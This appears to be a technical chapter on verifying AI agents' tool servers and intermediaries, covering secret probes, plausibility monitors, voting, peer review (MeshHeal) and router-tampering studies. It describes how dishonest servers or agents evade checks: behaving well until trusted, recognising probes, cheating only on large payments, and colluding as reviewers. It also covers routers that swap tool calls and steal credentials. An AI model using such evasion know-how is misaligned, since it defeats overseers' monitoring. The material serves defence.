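Server A is wrong on one request in twenty. If the team sends it 32 random probes, the chance that all 32 answers are correct is 0.95 to the 32nd power, or about 19 percent, so the team has an 81 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. To reach 95 percent, the team needs 59 probes.

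This calculation assumes that a single wrong answer rejects the server. ProbeID's original ceiling is much more lenient. With a single candidate, 32 probes and a tool that always repeats itself, the ceiling is 0.24, so even under exact equality ProbeID would refuse A only after eight wrong answers. At a five percent fault rate, A would give that many in about one check in 7,000. Using a whole bank of 512 probes lowers the ceiling to 0.06, but A would still usually pass because its average is 0.05.

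Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in a test on 38 read-only tools from eight servers. They fixed the rules and the simulated attacks before drawing the probes, which makes this the most convincing of their tests. When the altered tools gave wrong answers on one input in twenty, the original ceiling accepted the altered version of 14 of the 22 local tools with enough distinct inputs to test properly, even with all 512 probes. They then added sharper tests that account for the bank's finite size. For a tool that always gives the same answer to the same input, the sharper version of exact equality refuses after one mismatch, which is the rule behind the 81 percent. With the full bank, the sharper tests caught all the one-in-twenty faults that the probes reached, but when they used only part of the bank, they refused a genuine tool in up to 4.7 percent of draws.

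The original ceiling helps avoid refusing an honest tool that is somewhat noisy, but the sharper test is better at catching a rare fault. A currency server should hardly ever be wrong, so the payment team should use the sharper test, with a small tolerance for the day's market movement.

### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues first tested whether behaviour identifies a tool when descriptions can't. They used recorded responses from real tools and added up to eight impostors per tool, each with the original's description but with altered values or a missing field in its responses. With eight impostors and at most 12 probes, ProbeID picked the right tool in 95.6 percent of cases. Three methods that match descriptions each scored 11.1 percent, the same as choosing at random among the nine tools. Comparing hashes of the tool definitions also did no better than chance, because the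 impostors' definitions were identical to the original's.

The result is less impressive than the gap suggests, because the descriptions were identical and no method that reads only descriptions could have told them apart. A simple test for exact equality also did as well as ProbeID's structural distance. The 95.6 percent comes from a version that could not abstain. Twelve probes are too few for the guarantee, so with the thresholds that the theory prescribes, ProbeID decided only 69 of 450 cases, all correctly, and abstained on the rest.

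A second experiment measured how altered servers affect an agent's work. The researchers took 16 tasks from a public benchmark, MCP-Bench, that used four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced each server with an altered one that had the same name and tool descriptions. They then identified wrong values by sending every call again to the genuine server and comparing the results. The agent received wrong values in 15 of the 16 tasks without a check, and in 9 when ProbeID used each tool's whole bank.

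| Check before use | Calls with wrong values | Tasks affected, of 16 | Calls refused | Probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Structural distance, 32 probes | 35 | 13 | 31 | 8,398 |
| Structural distance, up to 512 probes | 20 | 9 | 102 | 126,428 |
| Exact equality, 32 probes | 22 | 8 | 84 | 8,412 |

Checking for exact equality gave about the same protection with a fifteenth of the probe calls. The difference between 8 and 9 tasks means little, because each figure comes from a single comparison run and the agent's path varies between runs. For tools with repeatable answers, exact equality is the better choice. ProbeID refused no calls when the servers were genuine.

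The benchmark's measure of task success stayed at 1.000 with or without the attack and with or without the check. An agent can finish its task and report success even when its numbers are wrong, just as the payment team can pay an invoice on time but overpay by 300 dollars. A team that monitors only task completion would have seen nothing wrong in any of these runs.

### How much tools change on their own

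A reference is useful only if honest tools keep giving the same answers. Chen and colleagues recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 published servers, then sent the same requests eleven more times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses, although the servers' version numbers stayed the same. None of the changes was evidence of malice. Three of the tools gave weather data, which is supposed to change. Three changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation brought in different dependencies. The seventh recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers moved steadily away from the reference until, by day 55, none of them matched at all.

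Larger studies have measured changes in what servers advertise. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of the entries changed in some way and 3.3 percent changed their description. Of the servers with enough observations, 75.2 percent never changed, and the most active 5 percent made 61 percent of all changes. Because the same few servers change repeatedly, extrapolating from the daily rate would have predicted that 35.8 percent of entries would change within 30 days, three times the true figure.

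Bharti tested a policy of re-checking mostly the servers that have changed before, and found that re-checking the top 5 percent would catch only about a fifth of the established servers whose descriptions later changed. It would also miss all new servers, which change most. The better policy was to re-check a server whenever the hash of its description changes, and to re-check all servers on a fixed schedule as well.

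These figures cover only registry entries, whose descriptions can't exceed 100 characters. Bharti points out that a server can change all its answers without changing its entry, so the figures don't show that three quarters of tools stayed the same, only that three quarters of entries did. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that none of the registry's 72,606 version records contained tool definitions. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed what they advertised. This is much higher than Bharti's monthly figure because it excludes servers that never published a second version and covers up to a year.

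Kraishan found 370 servers whose remote address had moved to a different host while their registry name stayed the same. This can happen for ordinary reasons, such as a change of hosting company, but a hijacked server might look the same. A team can easily notice a changed host, and should probe the server again before sending it more work.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the latest versions of the servers it studied had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and retired another 22.1 percent. A set of recorded responses would therefore need frequent updates.

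### Faults that probing can't find

If the tool was already compromised when the team recorded the reference, ProbeID will keep accepting the compromised answers and would reject an honest replacement. The team can avoid both errors by getting the known answers from an independent source, as it must for exchange rates anyway, but many tools have no such source.

A change can also affect behavior that the probes don't test. In the agent experiment, all the wrong values that got past the full check came from two tools. One computed a property of a matrix that the agent had to store on the server first. ProbeID's automatically generated requests named matrices that didn't exist, so the genuine server and the altered one returned the same error message. The other tool converted units in batches, and the generator could produce only seven different requests for it, none of which used an altered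 conversion. Both tools scored a distance of exactly zero, and more probes of the same kind would never have caught the changes.

Probes modelled on the team's own work might catch a compromised server that other probes miss. The payment team, for example, should ask for conversions of invoice-sized amounts in the currencies it pays in. This matters most if an attacker corrupts only large payments, because the server could then answer a thousand ten-euro probes correctly and still give a false answer for ten thousand euros.

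Probing can't detect data theft that leaves the responses intact either, so the team still has to send less and keep credentials narrow.

### Why secrecy matters more than the number of probes

An attacker who knows the probes in advance can make the server answer all of them correctly, however many there are, and cheat on everything else. Suppose instead that the team draws m probes at random and the attacker can't predict them. If the server behaves honestly on a share r of all possible requests, the chance that it behaves honestly on every probe is r to the power m, which shrinks quickly as m grows.

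Chen and colleagues tested this on a live tool that adds two numbers, using a bank of 256 requests and 160 trials for each setting. The impostor answered correctly on half of all inputs. Two secret probes identified the genuine tool in 70 percent of trials, four in 95.6 percent and eight in all of them. Against an impostor that was right on 90 percent of inputs, 16 probes succeeded in 84.4 percent of trials. A fixed set of probes that the impostor knew never succeeded, whatever its size. ProbeID abstained in those trials, but only because the genuine tool was also a candidate. If the impostor had already replaced the genuine tool, ProbeID would have accepted it.

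Probe questions also become less secret with use, because each probe reveals a question to the server, and a server that logs requests can identify the ones that repeat. If a team draws 32 probes a week from a bank of 512, the server will have received about half the bank after eleven weeks. The version of ProbeID in the agent experiment revealed far more because it sent the whole bank at every check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who learns from the probes and adapts.

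*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, tests an attack on online platforms that mix questions with known answers into paid tasks. Because the supply of such questions is limited, workers who pool what they see can identify them. The attack worked even against several forms of randomisation and questions generated by a program. Workers in the experiment spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the rest, so the overall quality of the work rose. A dishonest server would have no reason to answer the remaining questions well. Servers under one owner could also pool their logs to identify test questions, and this would be easier if agents from different companies shared a question bank.

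A server may recognise probes even if it hasn't seen them before. A payment team is unlikely to send thirty-two requests in one second or ask to convert zero euros. The team should spread its probes over the day among ordinary requests, using the same credentials and similar amounts. It has an advantage over ProbeID because it takes the right answers from a published rate, so it can use a new amount each time and never has to repeat a question.

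Keeping probes secret doesn't help against a server that waits before misbehaving. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) models servers that answer honestly for a set number of calls and then dishonestly, whatever the requests contain. The test server in *MCPShield* (2026) switches at a random point between the 5th and 15th call. A check at admission could cover only the honest phase of such a server, so the team has to keep probing for as long as it uses the server.

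### Tools with memory and tools that act

A probe runs the tool. Looking up a rate 32 times is harmless, but testing a payment tool the same way would make 32 payments. Probes must therefore be read-only or run in a sandbox where their effects don't matter.

MCP's `readOnlyHint` annotation lets a server declare that a tool changes nothing. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can set it to true "and delete your files anyway", and recommends sandboxing or network controls where a client needs a guarantee. Many servers omit such annotations, and clients should then assume that the tool may be destructive. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), the rate of missing safety annotations is 17.3 percentage points higher among randomly drawn servers than among curated ones. A person therefore has to decide which of an unvetted server's tools are safe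 to probe. Chen and colleagues used a hand-picked list of read-only tools for their census.

Some tools' answers depend on earlier calls. Chen and colleagues built a counter that adds one at every call and an impostor that adds two. When all the probes went to the same running server, the genuine counter's total kept rising, so even its answers were at the maximum distance from its own record, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When each round of probes went to a fresh copy of the server, ProbeID identified the genuine counter every time. A team can start fresh copies of a local server, but for a remote one it depends on the operator to provide a test environment, and a dishonest operator could run honest code there.

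Read-only probes leave the riskiest actions untested. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. When a request to create a repository specified only a name, version 1.3.0 made the repository public and version 1.4.0 made it private. The change was legitimate and made the server safer, but an agent that relies on the new default could publish private code if its request reached a machine still running the old version. No read-only probe would reveal this difference. Requests that explicitly asked for a private repository got one in both versions, so the best protection is for agents to state such settings every time.

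### Refused updates and the cost of checking

ProbeID can detect that a tool has changed, but not why. Chen and colleagues included three kinds of harmless update in their experiment with 38 tools. ProbeID correctly ignored a change of number format and field order, but it refused all 16 tools whose error messages had new wording. Of the seven local tools that had gained a field, it refused five with the structural distance and all seven with the sharper test.

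After a refusal, somebody has to decide whether the update is legitimate before recording a new reference. If they wrongly accept it, the new reference will contain the attacker's answers. MCP has no settled rule for this yet. The charter of MCP's Security Interest Group still lists as a topic whether changes after approval count as new versions, grounds for re-approval or security events. The server should do no important work until somebody has decided about the update, which disrupts the team's work little if it can use B and C instead.

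Normal variation in an honest tool's answers causes the opposite problem, because the more the answers vary from one call to the next, the higher ProbeID has to set its ceiling. On the noisiest weather tool in the test, the ceiling rose above the largest possible distance, so the original rule accepted a replacement that had changed every answer.

A full check takes up to 512 calls per tool. That took about two thirds of a second on a local server, but a weather tool that called a slow public service needed 4.2 minutes for a bank of only 96 questions. Recording the banks for the agent experiment took 76,174 calls, and measuring how often the tools' own repeated answers failed to match exactly took as many again. Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear saves many calls when a tool is badly wrong. Chen and colleagues tested a version that rejected completely altered local tools after eight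 calls on average, but it still needed 128 to accept a genuine one, and most checks in practice will be of genuine tools.

The payment team sends server A about 92 conversions a week, so 32 weekly probes would be a modest addition, raising its traffic by roughly a third. Server A's errors cost about 1,400 dollars a week. If A can't tell the probes from invoices, the chance that it passes two weekly checks is under 4 percent.

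## Judging results while real work is going on

Probing eventually finds a bad server but doesn't protect the payments made before then. Two weekly checks would probably expose server A, but by then the team would have overpaid by about 2,800 dollars. Probes also miss some faults entirely, as they did with two altered tools when Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID. To protect each payment, the team has to judge each result before using it.

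The team can test whether a result is plausible, send the same request to several servers, or have other agents review the work. All of these require extra calls or extra rules. They would be unnecessary if the model reading the result reliably detected errors by itself.

### Whether models notice wrong results

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the answer. The models often copied the wrong output and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47 percent lower than with no calculator. A short warning that the tool can be wrong helped a lot. With the warning, GPT-3.5's accuracy when reasoning step by step rose from 46 to 81 percent.

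Those models are old, and they had only one output to judge. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six later models as agents on 24 multi-step tasks, inserting a single fault partway through. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a well-formed wrong value. Even 58.8 percent overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had worked. Kraishan's altered numbers were off by 20 to 60 percent. Server A's rate of 1.13 is off by only 2.7 percent, so a payment agent would presumably miss it far more often.

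The warning that worked in 2024 did not help here. Kraishan told two of the models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and their detection rate did not change. One likely reason is that an agent mid-task has a plan to follow, whereas the models in the calculator test had nothing else to do.

An agent may also notice an error and use the result anyway. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the output that 14 models received from three kinds of tool. The models carried plausible false content into their final answers in 68.0 percent of cases for web search, 40.1 percent for summaries by another agent and 35.5 percent for code execution. When two Qwen models gave the corrupted answer in the code tasks, they had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88 and 96 percent of runs. Only 4.2 percent of the corrupted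 answers in search and code included a warning to the user. Stronger models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each still adopted roughly half of the false search results on a smaller set of questions.

Part of the trouble seems to be that models trust a result because it came from a tool. Six of the models adopted 40.2 percent of wrong calculations when a tool returned them, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same calculations. (The two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call tools.) Instructing models to verify conflicting results with further calls lowered the adoption rate from 40.2 to 30.4 percent for calculations and from 75.4 to 70.0 percent for search. The instruction is worth including because it takes only one line of text, but it does not replace an outside check.

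The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. By contrast, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that stopping four agents from writing out their reasoning raised the share of runs ending in a confident wrong answer from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. The two studies may not conflict, because Kraishan counted an agent as noticing a fault only if it said so, and the Qwen results show that a model can detect a conflict without reporting it.

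### Plausibility tests

A plausibility test is a rule, run by ordinary software, that a result must satisfy before the agent relies on it. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, draws on earlier work that suggests such rules should look for stale data, shifted numbers, and details that belong to a similar item.

Writing rules by hand for every tool would be slow. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, learn them from records of tasks that went normally. Their program looks for five kinds of regularity:

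- a value in the result repeats a value from the request, such as the currency;
- a number is always positive;
- a field takes one of a few known values;
- one number follows from another by a fixed formula;
- one date never comes before another.

The program adopts a rule only if the rule held in every record and enough records bear on it. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and attaches a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools that could do the job. The agent then decides what to do.

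On hard tasks with inserted faults, the rules flagged 79.6 percent of the silent faults and 1.39 percent of the sound results. Across four models, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. In follow-up tests, the gain came from the list of alternative tools. A warning without the list helped no more than no warning at all, and a vague caution with the list worked as well as a precise diagnosis. The payment team's alarm about server A should therefore name B and C as alternatives.

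The rules are weaker against faults that nobody considered when choosing the five kinds. In a test using faults modelled on a published list of real incidents, detection fell to 46 percent for faults outside the rules' vocabulary. Panthi and Abdelfattah also don't cover dishonest tools, and a dishonest server can easily satisfy such rules. Server A's wrong answer already does, because it has the right currencies, a positive rate and correct multiplication (10,000 × 1.13 = 11,300).

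Checking the agent's final answer against the tool outputs doesn't help here either. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that looks for the answer's main figures in what the tools returned and recomputes sums and averages. It cut confident wrong answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent overall, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent when a tool returned part of its data. In one of those runs, an agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750 because it had correctly added up the rows it received, which were only half of the total. Likewise, a payment of 11,300 dollars passes the check if it was correctly calculated from a false rate.

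The team therefore needs an outside source, such as the central bank's daily rate that its probes already use. It could hold any payment whose rate differs from that one by more than 1 percent. This would stop every payment for which server A returns 1.13, but a careful attacker could use the limit to decide how much to steal. A server that adds 0.9 percent to every rate would pass this check and take 99 dollars on each 10,000-euro invoice. That is 39,600 dollars a month over 400 conversions, compared with about 6,000 from server A's occasional large errors.

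To catch small steady errors, the team can use a change detector, which adds up evidence over many results. A common one is CUSUM (cumulative sum). The team starts a total at zero. After each conversion, it adds the percentage by which the rate exceeded the reference, subtracts an allowance of, say, 0.2, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes 2. For the server that overcharges by 0.9 percent, the total rises by 0.7 each time, so it reaches 2.1 and triggers the alarm after three conversions.

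An honest server can trigger the same alarm. If the euro has risen by 0.5 percent since the central bank published its rate, every honest conversion adds 0.3, and the total passes 2 at the seventh conversion, which the team reaches in about half a working day. Comparing A's quotes with those from other servers at the same moment solves this, because market movement affects them all alike.

### Servers that behave well until trusted

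A server's results can also be compared with its own past behavior, which suits cases where the server starts out honest and is sabotaged later. Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested this idea in TrustShiftProbe with 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. In each task, the server behaved honestly at first, then began one of nine kinds of manipulation, such as returning empty results, reversing the meaning of results, gradually shifting numbers, or returning genuine data about the wrong company.

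Without a defence, six models gave the attacker's answer in 69.5 percent of the sessions in which they received a manipulated result. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 60.2 percent, and GPT-4.1 the highest, at 74.1 percent. False data worked much better than attempts to extract secrets. A sudden attempt to make the agent fetch keys or passwords succeeded in at most 11.4 percent of sessions against any model. However, a version that gathered the secrets piece by piece succeeded in 54.8 percent of sessions against Claude Opus 4.8.

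Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the high figure to trust built during the honest phase. Their results don't establish this, because they report no matching runs in which the server lied from the first call. Yang and colleagues found nearly the same rate, 68.0 percent, in web search without an honest phase. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the simpler explanation is that models accept tool output from the start.

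The SHIELD defence sits between the agent and the server. During the server's honest phase, it learns what normal responses look like. The layer that needs the least computation checks for missing content, such as an empty result where earlier ones had data. The next layer compares numbers, fields and record counts with those seen earlier in the session, and flags a number that falls too far outside the usual spread. A third layer uses a language model to judge whether the response fits the request and resembles an earlier good one. SHIELD blocks a response when a flag is serious enough.

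SHIELD reduced the attacks' success rate from 69.5 to 42.7 percent, and in finance from 73.8 to 28.9 percent. It did little to stop attacks that returned genuine data about the wrong company (success fell from 90.6 to 74.0 percent), because nothing in such a response looks odd. When a server withheld its data, SHIELD could stop the agent from retrying forever but couldn't supply the missing data, which only a second server can provide.

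It also flagged 7.7 percent of honest responses. At that rate, the payment team would get about seven false alarms a week from its roughly 92 conversions.

An attacker who waits before lying leaves SHIELD a clean record to compare later answers with, whereas one who lies from the start corrupts that record. The attacker's best course is probably still to wait, and then to change the answers so gradually that no single step looks unusual. SHIELD cut the success rate of the study's drift attacks from 77.1 to 40.5 percent, but those attacks were not tuned to evade it, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues leave that test for later.

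### The same request to several servers

The team can ask A, B and C for the same conversion and use the middle rate, which avoids relying on any server's past record. If they return 1.130, 1.101 and 1.100, the team uses 1.101. As long as only one server is wrong, the middle value lies between two honest answers or equals one of them. For answers that are words or categories, the team uses the majority answer.

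Another advantage of a duplicated request over a probe is that it is real work, so a server gains nothing from learning to recognise test questions.

The benefit of majority voting depends on how often two servers are wrong together. Suppose each of three servers is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong 2.7 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), and all three are wrong 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³). A wrong answer therefore gets a majority at most 2.8 percent of the time. The rate may be lower because two wrong servers may give different answers, leaving no majority.

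Independence is a strong assumption, since all three servers might buy their rates from the same supplier or use the same hosting company. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a shared fault that makes them all return the same wrong answer, and that otherwise they err independently as before. The chance of a wrong majority becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7 percent, so most of the protection is lost. With five servers it is still about 5.8 percent, and no number of servers can bring it below 5 percent. One server from a separate source is therefore worth more than several that share a supplier. Ownership also matters, because a single operator who runs two of the three servers can decide every vote.

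Asking three servers every time triples the number of calls. The team can get the same protection with fewer calls by asking two servers and calling the third only if they disagree. In the independent example, this takes about 2.2 calls per request on average, and the wrong-majority figure stays at 2.8 percent. If that is still too many calls, the team can duplicate all large payments and a random quarter of the rest. A random quarter of the week's conversions is 23, which gives a 69 percent chance of catching at least one of A's errors that week. Payments the team doesn't duplicate remain unprotected.

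Duplication has two drawbacks regardless of the number of calls. Each extra server sees the request, so the team's data spreads further, which is another reason to send only an amount and two currencies. Duplication is also, like probing, safe only for lookups.

### What one alarm is worth

All these checks sometimes flag honest servers, and when most servers are honest, false alarms can outnumber true ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 servers are bad, and a check catches 90 percent of bad servers but wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. It raises 18 true alarms, and 49 false ones from the 980 good servers. If the team knows only that a server set off one alarm, the chance that the server is bad is 18 out of 67, or about 27 percent.

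A second alarm changes this a great deal if it is independent of the first. About 16 of the bad servers (81 percent) set off both alarms, as do two or three of the good ones (0.25 percent), so a server that sets off both has an 87 percent chance of being bad. Independence matters here as much as it did for voting. Two alarms on the same afternoon may both come from one jump in the market, in which case the second adds almost no evidence.

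The proportion of bad servers matters just as much. If a third of the servers were bad, a single alarm from the same check would be right 90 percent of the time. Experiments often use proportions this high because rare faults take many trials to study, so alarms look more trustworthy in experiments than they would be in ordinary use.

The team should match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, it can hold the payment and ask another server, which delays the payment a few seconds if the alarm was false. It should have more evidence than a single alarm before dropping a server altogether.

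### Review by other agents: MeshHeal

MeshHeal, the system that Chen and colleagues designed for decentralised networks of agents, builds this graded response into its rules. Each agent has certain abilities, such as calculation or reasoning about diagrams, and a task passes between neighbouring agents until they have applied all the abilities it needs. Reviews protect the current task immediately, and their scores accumulate into a judgement about the agent that did the work.

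For the current task, every contribution goes through these steps before anyone uses it:

1. **Repeated review.** A neighbour in good standing with the relevant ability scores the contribution from 0 to 1 in three separate model calls. The middle score counts, so one stray score has no effect.
2. **Committee.** If the middle score is 0.40 or lower, if the three scores disagree strongly, or if the agent is already under suspicion, two reviewers take over. They score the work separately, read each other's explanations and score it again. The final score is the average of their second scores.
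3. **Correction.** If the final score is 0.40 or lower, both reviewers write a corrected version, and one of them combines the two into a replacement. The low score still goes on the record of the agent that produced the original.

The disagreement rule in step 2 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55. The standard deviation of three scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed about 0.58, so the rule applies only when the scores are close to 0, 1 and 1.

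To judge the agent itself, MeshHeal compares its scores with those of neighbours who did the same kind of task with the same ability. The shortfall is the neighbours' recent average score minus the agent's score. MeshHeal averages the agent's last eight shortfalls and then asks whether that average is unusual, given how much healthy agents vary:

z = (x − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

Here x is the agent's average shortfall, m is the median of the average shortfalls among neighbours in good standing, and p is the 25th percentile of those same averages. The difference m − p measures the normal spread. MeshHeal measures the spread below the median because an undetected failing neighbour would stretch the spread above it. The floor of 0.10 keeps tiny differences from looking important when the neighbours score almost the same.

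Suppose an agent's average shortfall is 0.30, the median is 0.02 and the 25th percentile is −0.03. The spread is 0.05, so the floor of 0.10 applies, and z is (0.30 − 0.02) / 0.10 = 2.8. That is above the isolation threshold of 2, and a second result above 2 at the next update would isolate the agent.

| State | What the agent does | How it enters the state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary work with ordinary review | z below 1.2 |
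| Watched | Ordinary work, but a committee reviews all of it | z of 1.2 or more, or one result below 2 after isolation |
| Isolated | No ordinary work; it only passes on messages | z of 2 or more at two updates in a row |

MeshHeal changes an agent's state only after at least three comparisons. An isolated agent would never produce new evidence if it got no work, so MeshHeal gives it recovery probes. Once ten tasks have passed, a neighbour sends the agent the next suitable real task, and a committee reviews the result. A single z below 2 moves the agent to the watched state, and a later z below 1.2 returns it to normal. The probe puts the task at little risk because the committee can replace a bad answer.

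### How well MeshHeal worked

Chen and colleagues tested six agents on three collections of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions. Halfway through each run, they secretly replaced the model behind two of the agents with a much weaker one. The two agents kept answering politely and in the right format, but their answers were bad.

During the degraded half, MeshHeal answered 83.9 percent of tasks correctly, no worse than its 83.1 percent before the fault. It used about 51,000 tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The best rival, Symphony, reached 80.7 percent with 115,000 tokens by running several plans in parallel and voting on the result. RAPS, which routes work by reputation, used slightly fewer tokens than MeshHeal but answered only 65.3 percent of tasks correctly.

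In a second experiment, the two agents failed and recovered at different times. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 81.2 percent for MeshHeal and 80.6 for Symphony, but MeshHeal again used less than half the tokens. Lower token use is therefore the more dependable of its two advantages. On average over five runs, MeshHeal isolated one agent 8 tasks after it failed and the other after 12, and kept both out until they recovered. Their return to normal took about 45 tasks because a recovered agent must replace bad scores in its average and gets a probe at most once every ten tasks.

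Chen and colleagues compared peer comparison with two simpler detectors that looked only at an agent's own scores, using two pairs of strong and weak models. Peer comparison made no errors with either pair. With the first pair, a fixed threshold wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, and CUSUM wrongly isolated two of them. With the second pair, the fixed threshold made no mistakes, but CUSUM missed one of the two failing agents. The scores' normal level and spread vary from model to model, so settings that suit one pair can fail with another. These tests involved few agents, but MeshHeal also isolated every failing agent in larger networks of up to 576 agents.

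Removing correction also lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points in the degraded half of one test. In a sample of final answers that went to correction, the reviewers fixed 15 of 32 wrong answers and made 1 of 32 right answers wrong.

### What MeshHeal would do with server A

The failures in these experiments were easy to see, with healthy agents averaging a review score of 0.89 and failing ones 0.08. On the first review, the low-score rule flagged 90 percent of the failing agents' work and 5.3 percent of the healthy agents' work, almost the same rates as in the example with 1,000 servers. But a third of the agents here were failing, so a flag was far more likely to be right than it would be where bad servers are rare.

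Server A fails much less often. Suppose that reviewers give a correct rate 0.9 and a wrong one 0, that the other servers always score 0.9, and that the median shortfall is 0.02 as before. One wrong rate among A's last eight gives an average shortfall of about 0.11 and a z of 0.9, which is too low for the watched state. Two wrong rates give a z just above 2, but at A's error rate only about 6 percent of runs of eight conversions contain two or more errors. A would spend most of the month in good standing and occasionally be isolated until its probes came back correct. A longer window would suit a rare fault better but would slow the reaction to a sudden one.

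MeshHeal would also need adapting, because it judges agents rather than tool servers. The team could treat each conversion server as an agent and have the team's own agents review the rates. But a language model doesn't have today's exchange rate, so a reviewer without its own source could only check whether a rate is plausible, and 1.13 is. For such lookups, peer review adds little to querying B and C. It is more useful for servers that write summaries or analyses, where two good answers rarely match word for word and a vote can't determine which is right.

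The greater gap is that no agent in the experiments was trying to cheat. A weak model fails on easy and hard tasks alike, whether or not a committee is checking its work, but a dishonest agent could give wrong answers only when a large payment is at stake. Once isolated, it could guess that the rare tasks it still receives are probes, answer them well and be readmitted.

Reviewers could cheat as well. MeshHeal picks them from neighbours in good standing, so an attacker that behaves well for long enough can become one and mark down honest rivals or approve an accomplice's work. Even honest reviewers help only while most of them are competent. If all the neighbours degrade together, for example because they use the same model, their scores fall together, so the shortfall stays near zero and MeshHeal does not detect the problem.

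None of the checks can show where on the route an error arose. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), which covers scientific tools, treats a silent failure as a property of the whole chain between the agent and the tool, so the tool itself may not be at fault. Voting doesn't solve this problem. If the team reaches A, B and C through intermediary R1, a dishonest R1 can change all three rates to 1.13, and the vote will be unanimous.

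## Finding out whether the server or an intermediary is at fault

Suppose the payment team asks server A for a conversion through intermediary R1 and gets a rate of 1.13 when the true rate is 1.10. Either A sent a wrong rate or R1 changed a correct one. If the team asks A again through R2 and gets the correct rate, that would be only weak evidence that R1 was at fault. A is wrong on only one request in twenty, so even if A caused the first error, a repeated request will probably return the right rate by any route. The team has to compare error counts over many requests, and it needs server B as well as A to interpret them.

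### Comparing the four routes

The table shows where errors would appear over many requests, depending on what is faulty.

| Faulty part | A through R1 | A through R2 | B through R1 | B through R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Errors | Errors | Clean | Clean |
| R1 | Errors | Clean | Errors | Clean |
| A and R1 | Errors | Errors | Errors | Clean |
| A and R2 | Errors | Errors | Clean | Errors |
| B and R1 | Errors | Clean | Errors | Errors |
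| R1 and R2, or A and B | Errors | Errors | Errors | Errors |
| Only the combination of A and R1 | Errors | Clean | Clean | Clean |

If there is only one fault, asking A through R2 and B through R1 is enough to find it. Two faults can make those tests misleading. If A and R2 are both bad, the tests give the same results as when only A is bad, so the team might replace A with B but keep using R2. Only the fourth route, B through R2, reveals the second fault. If all four routes show errors, the team can ask server C through R1. C's answers should be correct if the servers are at fault and wrong if the intermediaries are.

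As with probes, each route needs 59 requests for a 95 percent chance of showing at least one error at A's error rate. The team can send every real conversion over all four routes until it reaches that number, which adds 177 lookups and takes a little over three working days at its usual volume. A single wrong rate from A through R2 shows that R1 isn't the only problem. Fifty-nine correct rates are weaker evidence that R1 is the only problem, since a faulty A would produce such a run about 5 percent of the time.

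In the last row of the table, R1 may be changing only A's answers, or A may be giving false rates only to requests that arrive from R1. Both would produce the same evidence, so the team can't tell which is at fault, but it can stop using R1 to reach A.

The comparison also assumes that the routes are separate. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys model access from a reseller, which buys it from an aggregator, which goes through another router. The developer configures only the first of these and can't see the rest. If R1 and R2 both forward to the same hidden router and that router is faulty, all four routes show errors. A direct connection to A, where its operator offers one, is a better comparison than R2 because it has no intermediaries.

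### How often routers tamper

The best evidence on dishonest intermediaries comes from routers that connect agents to language models. These routers relay the model's instructions to the agent's tools, so they could change a rate or the account number in a payment order. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They sent a coding agent's traffic through each router, ran every returned tool call in a sandbox, and watched for unexpected connections, file changes and processes. They also exposed planted credentials to the routers, so that any later use would show that somebody had copied them.

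Nine routers, one paid and eight free, replaced a tool call with a command or software package that an attacker controlled. With 17 of the free routers, somebody used a planted Amazon cloud credential after the router had seen it. One router also drained a planted cryptocurrency wallet, which held less than 50 dollars. About 2 percent of the routers tampered with answers. More of them leaked secrets, which comparing answers cannot reveal. The sample comes from the cheap end of the market and includes no routers sold to large companies. One case among the 28 paid routers is too few to show whether they are safer than free ones.

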